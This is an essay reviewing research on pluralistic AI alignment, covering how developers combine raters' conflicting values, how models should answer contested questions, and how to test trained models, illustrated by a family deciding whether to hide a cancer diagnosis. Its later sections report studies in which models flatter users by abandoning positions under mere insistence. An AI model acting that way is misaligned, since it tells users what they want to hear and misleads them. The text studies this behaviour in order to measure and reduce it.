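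1. A chatbot asks what the participant would pay attention to when answering the prompt. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves.
2. It turns their replies into a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to. One participant's criterion for the abortion prompt was whether the model could help the girl find people with more life experience.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser, and a majority "yes" creates a link from the old value to the new one in that context.
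4. PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, finds the winning values. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values that score well.

The 85 values and the 100 links between them form a *moral graph*. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis votes for comparison, and their method did better on every question about legitimacy.

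The researchers hope that the graph can bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts. Women who had had or considered an abortion expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. This value rose to the top as the researchers added more participants' links, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is a single example, but it shows that the two ways of counting can favour different values.

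The method avoids many conflicts by finding that people had different contexts in mind, or by finding a value that balances two others. In the daughter's case, a balancing value might be to let the father learn as much as he wants at his own pace. If no such value emerges, which happened about 4 percent of the time, the researchers leave the conflict out of the graph and the model has to use its own discretion. They also found one small cycle, in which each value counted as wiser than the next, and ignored its links. These cases are rare, but they are the ones a developer interested in framework disagreement would want to examine.

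Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from all three prompts and asked which would be wise to use for their own. Participants chose cards written for their own prompt 38.2 percent of the time and cards from the other prompts 38.3 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. But the result fits poorly with their claim that values depend heavily on context, since advice about abortion and advice about homework should then call for different cards. The software had preselected cards similar to the participant's own, which may partly explain the result.

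The stories are another weak point. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they say it is unclear how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing people an equally good story for the opposite change would help to measure that effect. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they don't know whether the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

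### When majorities contradict themselves

All these methods collect views on general points and expect them to guide particular decisions. But a majority can hold views that don't fit together, even if every individual is consistent. Suppose withholding the news from the father is justified only if two claims are both true:

- **P**: the news would seriously harm him.
- **Q**: preventing serious harm outweighs his claim to know.

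| | P | Q | Withhold the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three raters accept P, two accept Q, and two reject withholding. A model that learned all three majority views would output that both conditions hold and that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that a better voting rule can't remove this problem entirely. Their theorem is a relative of Arrow's, but it concerns judgments instead of rankings. They ask for a rule that meets six conditions:

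- It works for every combination of individually consistent judgments.
- The collective judgments are consistent.
- It treats all individuals alike.
- It has no bias between two rival sets of judgments. If some people prevail when they hold one set against the rest, they would also prevail if the two sides swapped.
- The collective judgment on each question depends only on what individuals think about that question.
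- If someone adopts the group's judgments as their own, the group's judgments don't change.

No rule meets all six when three or more questions constrain each other as these do. Any two of the majority's views here are compatible, but all three together are contradictory.

Replacing yes-or-no votes with numerical ratings does not prevent inconsistent group judgments. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Their median estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros. These are inconsistent, because 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion.

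The theorem also applies when raters disagree about how the questions are connected. For example, a rater who thinks the decision belongs to the family would withhold the news even if P were false. Dietrich and List show that the group can judge the connection itself as a further question.

One solution is to drop the condition that the group decides each question separately. In a *premise-based* procedure, the group votes on P and Q and derives the conclusion. This group would withhold the news, although two of its three members think that is wrong. If it votes only on the conclusion, it tells the father but has no agreed reason for doing so. Constitutional AI resembles the premise-based procedure, because people vote on principles and the model derives answers from them. The public may therefore reject answers that follow from principles it voted for.

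A premise-based procedure also gives raters a reason to misreport their judgments. Rater 2 accepts P but doesn't want to withhold the news. If this rater claims to reject P, a majority forms against it and the news isn't withheld. Dietrich and List prove that a rule that accepts every combination of judgments can prevent such manipulation only if it meets the last two conditions on the list. A rule that lets P and Q settle the third question fails one of them.

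The choice of premises matters too. P and Q seem natural premises here, since one is about the facts and the other about priorities. But someone could also start from a firm conviction that hiding the news is wrong and conclude that preventing harm can't outweigh the father's claim.

The majority's views don't contradict each other if the raters can be ordered so that each accepts everything the next one accepts. For example, if Rater 3 rejected both P and Q, the majority would accept P, reject Q and reject withholding, which is Rater 2's view. A panel might fit this pattern if the raters who most fear harm also give it the most weight, but raters from different cultures may well combine fears and priorities in other ways.

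A higher threshold can also prevent the contradiction. If the group adopts only views that more than two thirds of its members hold, it can never adopt all three incompatible views, because at least one person would have to hold all three. But none of the views in the table has more than two thirds, so this panel would have no position. Even a high threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone accepts the whole list. If 85 percent of participants supported each of the 95 ideas in a constitution, the average participant would still not support about 14 of them.

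Conitzer and colleagues suggest connecting principles with cases by having raters rank answers and also say how well each answer satisfies every principle on a fixed list. The system would learn to score answers on each principle separately, and then learn how to combine the scores. This would at least base the trade-offs between principles on people's judgments of cases instead of leaving them to the model. But raters would have to express their reasons in terms of the listed principles, so someone would still have to choose those principles.

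### Norms for communities and roles

People can also follow a rule without agreeing with it. Leibo and colleagues point out that a losing party may accept a judge's ruling because it regards the court as legitimate. Others comply out of self-interest, habit or fear of punishment. The researchers conclude that AI developers should rely less on shared values and more on institutions that manage conflict.

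They propose four design principles. Systems should have rich information about the setting they work in, and they should keep adapting to feedback. The other two principles concern who sets the norms. Under *community customisation*, each community shapes the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society. Under *polycentric governance*, several overlapping centres of authority, such as users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each have their own responsibilities. The company that makes the underlying model would maintain basic safeguards, and others would adapt the model for their setting. A counselling app for a religious community could then advise the daughter differently from a hospital's assistant.

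In a related proposal, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. People who want different things from life can still agree on what a good doctor or librarian should do. A hospital's assistant would have duties to the patient, while a family's private assistant would have duties to the person using it.

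Both proposals work well while the systems are used separately. But suppose the daughter follows her community app's advice and keeps the diagnosis secret, and her father asks the hospital's assistant whether he has cancer. The hospital's norms favour answering him, which conflicts with the app's norms. Letting each community follow its own norms can't settle this, because both sets of norms apply to the same man.

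Role-based norms seem easier to agree on at first, but they depend on a view of what a hospital owes its patients, which is part of the dispute. Under these norms, the hospital's assistant serves the patient, so it should answer him, while the daughter's app may advise her but should not instruct the hospital. People on both sides might accept this division of labour, but someone who thinks a hospital serves the whole family would define the assistant's role differently. In the Los Angeles survey, only 28 percent of older Korean Americans thought that the patient should make the decisions about life support.

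Leibo and colleagues expect such conflicts at the boundaries between communities, such as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They look to courts, legislatures and negotiation to manage these conflicts, as societies already do. This is sensible, but it requires some authority above the communities to rank their norms. The proposal reduces the number of questions that need a common answer, and leaves the hardest ones to existing institutions.

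A community's norms may not suit all its members either. Korean Americans in Los Angeles, for example, were split almost evenly over disclosure. Letting people choose their own systems would help, but the father has no say in which app his daughter uses.

Conitzer and colleagues compare using separate systems to a dinner party that splits up because its members prefer different restaurants. They warn that separate systems may divide people needlessly and conflict with one another. A national government may have to choose a single system for all its citizens.

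### Who decides which views to exclude

Every procedure leaves some views out. Rawls sought a consensus only among "reasonable" outlooks, roughly those whose holders will cooperate on fair terms with people who disagree. Leibo and colleagues accept that a plural society needs to share some condemnations widely, such as that of war crimes. They defend these as practical conditions for living together rather than as timeless truths. Few people would object to such limits, but the exclusions are often less obvious in practice.

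The vote on a public constitution excluded views at several points. Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cited a survey from March 2023 in which 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, and assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much. It might do so in a vote about telling patients the truth, because it would probably remove many older people, and among the Korean Americans in Los Angeles the oldest were half as likely as the rest to favour disclosure.

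Moderators then removed about three quarters of the statements. Their published criteria covered duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, and hateful or offensive ones. Removing duplicates is fairly harmless, but judging relevance is less so. For example, the moderators dropped a statement that AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that changing a constitution would not give the model the ability to do it. That may be technically correct, but the statement also expressed a view about what a model owes to people other than its user. Deciding what is offensive requires a moral judgment, which the researchers made before anyone voted.

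The moral graph excludes some views partly through the format of its interview. A participant who starts with a rule or a slogan has to keep talking until the chatbot can describe a personal value. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people felt equally well represented however ideological their first reply had been, which is evidence against the suspicion that the chatbot talks them out of their views. Still, someone who believes that children must obey their parents' wishes may hold this as a duty, and a card about what to notice when making a choice no longer expresses it as one.

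No vote can settle these matters completely, because someone has to decide who may take part in that vote too. Developers can make the decisions easier to challenge by separating exclusions for form from exclusions for content, publishing the removed statements with the reasons, and letting people outside the company review them. They can also rerun the procedure with the disputed statements included and see whether the result changes. Suppose a moderator deletes "The AI should help families keep bad news from a patient" as harmful. The published results would then show broad agreement on honesty, and readers couldn't tell how many participants would have voted for the deleted statement.

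## Writing answers for users who disagree, and checking the trained model

After the developer has chosen the raters, a rule for combining their judgments and perhaps some principles, the model still has to reply to the daughter. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can respond to disagreement among the people it serves. It can set out the range of reasonable views, adopt the perspective a user asks for, or give each view as often as the population does. The model can also ask for more context before it answers.

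### Four answers to the daughter

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The daughter might read:

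> Families disagree about this. Some keep the news from the patient because they see bearing it as their job and want his last months to be calm. Others ask him how much he wants to know and follow his answer, because it is his life.

This suits a question that someone has time to think over. It is a bad way to answer a factual question, such as whether cancer is contagious, because presenting two sides would create a false balance. It also gives little help to a daughter about to walk into her father's hospital room. Someone also has to decide which answers the window includes. The sample leaves out T (tell him everything now), which is nobody's first choice, although the autonomy group values it almost as highly as S (ask him first). Whether T belongs in the window depends on whether "agree" means choosing an answer or accepting it.

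A *steerable* model answers from a perspective that the user or developer specifies. Suppose the daughter explains that in her family the children bear such news for their parents, and asks for help with that:

> It would help to agree on who will speak to his doctors, and to tell the doctors what your family wants. You can then decide together what to say if he asks what is wrong, so that you don't each tell him a different story.

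Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes encourages stereotypes. For example, the model might guess the daughter's view from her ethnicity. Developers will also want to rule out some perspectives, such as hateful ones. Steering is least suitable when the user's perspective governs a decision about someone else. That is the case here, because the father has not asked for an answer from the family's point of view.

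A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of people favour F (follow the family's wish) and 40 percent favour S, six daughters in ten would read the first of these answers and four would read the second:

> Follow your family's wish, and keep the diagnosis from him.

> Ask him how much he wants to know before your family decides anything.

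Researchers can use such a model to test a survey or simulate a population. It is a poor adviser, because each daughter sees one view and never learns that the model gives others a different one. Sorensen and colleagues add that the model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. It also can't be fully combined with Overton pluralism, since a model that always sets out every view never gives the single view that most people would give.

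Finally, the model can ask for context:

> Has he asked what is wrong, or ever told you how much he would want to know? What will the others say if he asks them?

Asking questions helps when the right advice depends on facts the daughter left out. It wastes her time if she has already given them, or if no answer would change the advice. The questions also slightly favour one side, because asking what the father wants treats his wishes as relevant.

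Automatic grading may make models less likely to ask clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score answers to ambiguous prompts out of ten. Answers that covered several readings of the prompt averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

### Telling users that others disagree

A model can express many views across its users while agreeing with each of them. Suppose it supports the daughter when she says she won't tell their father, then supports her brother when he says he will. The model has expressed both views, but each sibling hears only their own. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this is the main way today's assistants fail to be pluralistic. They trace it to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them.

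They want models to do three things. *Scoping* means presenting a contested view as one among several. *Signalling* means pointing out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence. *Repair* means changing position only for a reason, such as a new argument, and never just because the user insists. If the daughter wrote that she had decided to keep the secret and wanted the model to confirm that she was right, it could reply:

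> I can help you keep this from him. Some families first ask the patient whether he wants to know, because he may already suspect and have nobody to talk to. If he has told you he would rather not know, that is a strong reason to keep to your plan.

After giving this reply, the model can still adopt her family's perspective if asked. It can help her act on a view without assuring her that no reasonable person holds another.

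Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how models behave under pressure with 198 two-message scripts, in which the user states a contested view and then insists on it without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 percent of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 percent of a subset of 100. Independent coders judged only 18 percent of Claude's revisions and 11 percent of GPT-4o's to be principled. Claude described a view as partial in 25 percent of its first replies and 12 percent of its second.

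The study's design makes these figures look worse than ordinary use might. The second message never contained a new reason, so the model had to find one itself to make a principled revision. Coders recorded unclear cases as capitulation, and a third of the scripts began with a broadly correct claim. Both models are also fairly old. The differences between topics are more informative. The models did best on questions with checkable facts and worst on interpersonal and professional ones, and the daughter's question is interpersonal.

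Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that people will disagree about what counts as a principled reason. A strict standard might admit only published research, while a looser one would also admit lived experience. If a model changed its advice because an eldest sister said she knew what her mother could bear, it would be capitulating by the strict standard but revising properly by the looser one. They suggest reporting scores under more than one standard.

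Developers can cause a similar problem when they adapt a model to a whole group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tests for it with groups defined by traits such as political party, sex and education.

### Five checks on the trained model

| Check | Fault it reveals | How the fault looks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on raters and groups left out of training | the model fits its own raters and few others | accuracy drops for new raters, or is near 50 percent for a whole group |
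| Satisfaction of the worst-served group | a good average hides people whom the model fails | one group is far below the rest, and stays there when new members are asked |
| Confidence where people split | the model treats a contested question as settled | score gaps are as wide on split pairs as on agreed ones |
| Pairs on which all raters agree | the model treats a settled question as open, or gets it wrong | scores are close together or reversed on unanimous pairs |
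| Refitting with a different rater mix | the advice depends on whom the developer recruited | the top answer changes with the mix |

**New raters and groups.** The developer has to divide the data by person, so that nobody's choices appear in both training and testing. *PEBS* (2026) divides PRISM this way, with 1,113 raters for training and 278 others for testing. Its base reward model predicted 64 percent of the new raters' choices. How good that is depends on how much the raters disagree. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair, a model that ignores who is choosing can be right at most 60 percent of the time. PRISM has only one rater per item, so nobody can calculate this limit from its data.

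A reward model can be accurate without having learned individual preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about the user picked the answer that suited the user 70 to 75 percent of the time, because most people want some of the same things, such as a clear structure. Models that received the user's actual criteria reached 98 to 99 percent.

Leaving out a whole community is a harder test and is closer to what happens when a company releases its model in a new country. If the model predicts ratings, the developer should compare the spread of the predicted and real ratings as well as their averages. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. If half of the new raters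 give an answer 1 and half give it 5, a model that predicts 3 for everyone has the right average but a distance of two points.

A model can have higher overall accuracy than another and still serve a minority worse. Suppose a developer tests two rankings on all three pairs of answers to the daughter. The ranking F, S, T predicts every choice of the 60 percent in the family group but only a third of the autonomy group's choices, for an overall accuracy of 73 percent. The ranking S, F, T predicts two thirds of each group's choices, for an overall accuracy of 67 percent. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will choose F, S, T.

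Matching the population's spread of answers has the same weakness. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally sized groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps these figures gives A half the time overall, as the people do, but is wrong about both groups.

Accuracy is only a proxy for satisfaction. To measure satisfaction, the developer has to show the finished model's answers to people from each group and ask whether they would want to receive them. Small samples make the worst result look worse than it is. If 60 percent of the people in each of 20 groups were satisfied, and the developer sampled 50 people per group, the lowest result would average about 47 percent. The developer should therefore test the lowest-scoring group again with new people.

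Testing a model with questions about a group can't replace asking the group's members. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) gave a reward model questions about social groups. With refusals removed, the model scored the correct answer highest on 33 percent of the questions about East Asians and 55 percent of those about Italians. This suggests the model treats these groups differently as subjects, but doesn't show how well it would serve them as users.

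A check of the model's confidence on split pairs needs a matching check on unanimous pairs, because a model that is unsure about everything looks suitably cautious when people split. Zhang and colleagues found that training a reward model on every rating instead of majority labels reduced its average confidence on agreed pairs in MultiPref from 79 to 67 percent. But the model hadn't learned where people disagree. When they used small score gaps to find the contested pairs, both versions did slightly worse than chance.

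The developer should run the same comparison on the finished model by sampling many answers to each prompt, since strong optimisation can make the model give nearly the same answer every time, even if that answer scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) labels answers to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". For open-ended answers, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks that measure how many human viewpoints a model covers. OvertonBench relies on human judgments, and PluralEval groups the opinions in real online discussions and checks which appear in the model's answers.

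A language model that grades answers may miss this fault because it has the same one. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73 percent of those they agreed on. They also looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the answer that complied in all 21.

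Changing the mix of raters can change the reward model's top answer. In the daughter's case, it switches from S to F once the family group exceeds two thirds of the raters. The developer should also refit the model with new raters in the original proportions. If the top answer changes then too, the cause is too little data rather than the mix. The developer should test several qualities, because a change in raters may affect only some of them. Ali and colleagues found that training on liberal or white raters' judgments of emotional awareness had no significant effect on the models' toxicity.

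### Whether models agree more than people do

Developers can also compare agreement among models with agreement among people. Pothugunta and Lalor did this with the World Values Survey, using cultural consensus theory, which estimates how far a group's answers follow one shared pattern. They used six versions of the prompt to ask ten models to answer questions on 12 topics as people in each of ten countries would. They compared how much of the agreement the main pattern explained among the models and among the survey respondents.

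In the five more ethnically diverse countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States), the models showed more agreement than people on 10 of the 12 topics. In the five less diverse countries (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands), they did so on eight. For this selection of topics, each cell gives the figure for the more diverse countries first.

| Topic | Models' agreement minus people's, in percentage points | Questions with the same consensus answer |
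|---|---|---|
| Corruption | +23, +12 | 80%, 88% |
| Religious values | +17, +18 | 100%, 80% |
| Science and technology | +20, +15 | 36%, 48% |
| Happiness and well-being | −3, −31 | 44%, 36% |
| Ethical values and norms | −10, −22 | 34%, 50% |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly matched the people's answer but overstated how widely people share it. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that people mostly did not give. On ethical values, the topic closest to the daughter's question, people agreed with one another more than the models did, and the models missed the people's consensus answer on at least half of the questions. The study is therefore poor support for a general claim that models obscure moral disagreement.

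The smaller positive gaps may not mean much. Each group of models supplied only 60 sets of answers, and the main pattern explains a larger share of the variation by chance when the group is small. With random answers to ten unrelated questions, it would explain about 20 percent of the variation for 60 respondents and 13 percent for 1,000. Five of the ten models also belonged to one family, Qwen. Agreement between models also does not show how much one model's answers vary.

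### Whether training narrows the range of answers

Early studies suggested that *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, makes answers less varied. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models such as LLaMA 2 with survey respondents and found that nearly all matched people's spread of answers better before post-training than after.

Newer models show a similar drop in variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten answers to each of 200 questions from two versions of Qwen3-14B. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.6. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so some of the lost variety may have been error. The study also grouped answers by shared wording, so two phrasings of one idea could count as different.

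*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much outputs differed in meaning at each stage of training for Olmo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
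|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93 percent of their variety. Most of the loss came from imitation, before any training on comparisons, and it was greatest in the Think version, which imitated only two other models. On prompts from PRISM, the Think version lost 78 percent of its variety. But its answers to those prompts still contradicted each other fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected different views or incoherence. Language models had generated or judged the comparisons, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pooling ratings from people who disagree.

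Some narrowing is worth accepting in exchange for better answers. On creative writing, both finished versions beat the base model in more than 97 percent of comparisons. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a dilemma between base models, which give varied but weak answers, and finished models, which give good but uniform ones, and proposes combining the two.

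Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowing begins earlier, when models learn from ordinary text. They trained a base model on about 1,000 examples, including metaphors on unrelated topics, and it then compared time to a river in nearly half of its metaphors about time. Adding one example that used the model's favourite image for a topic raised that image's share to between 48 and 92 percent. One example with an odd image, such as time as a sandwich, had almost no effect, but five to seven copies were enough to teach it. Their conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies existing favourites but can't introduce new ones is therefore too strong. Their results are compatible with those for Olmo if models acquire favourites from ordinary text and later examples determine how strongly those favourites show. The experiments also tested metaphors, which are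 very different from moral views.

A narrow default would matter less if users could still ask for another perspective. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday decisions that set one cultural value against another, such as individualism against collectivism. They trained three models to favour one side of each of six such contrasts. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they stopped following prompts to take the other side. This happened later in free-form answers, so some models could still argue for a view they no longer picked from a list.

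On most of the questions where the models ignored the requested side, they also failed a separate test of whether they could tell which answer expressed which side. Further training Llama-3.1 to identify the sides raised its success at both identifying them and answering from the requested one from near zero to over 90 percent, and the model largely kept its default. This doesn't establish that one failure caused the other. The prompts for the two tasks were also very similar, which may explain part of the recovery. Training on only one side is harsher than ordinary post-training, which mixes many goals, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not that it has happened to released models.

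Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default itself from narrowing. The developer sets a target share $q$ for each perspective, and training penalises the model for departing from it. If ordinary training would give perspective $s$ the share $p(s)$, the new share is proportional to

$$p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, as before, and a smaller $\eta$ makes the penalty stronger. Without the penalty, F's lead of 0.41 points over S gave it 98 percent of the answers at $\beta=10$. With a target of 60 percent F, it gets 90 percent if $\eta$ is 10 and 68 percent if $\eta$ is 1. In the second case S keeps at least 30 percent however strong the optimisation becomes.

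So far they have tried a practical version in only two settings, where it moved the models' answers closer to the target. It applies the target to all relevant prompts together, because checking each prompt separately would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 60–40 target by always recommending secrecy to daughters who ask about their fathers and always recommending openness to those who ask about their mothers.
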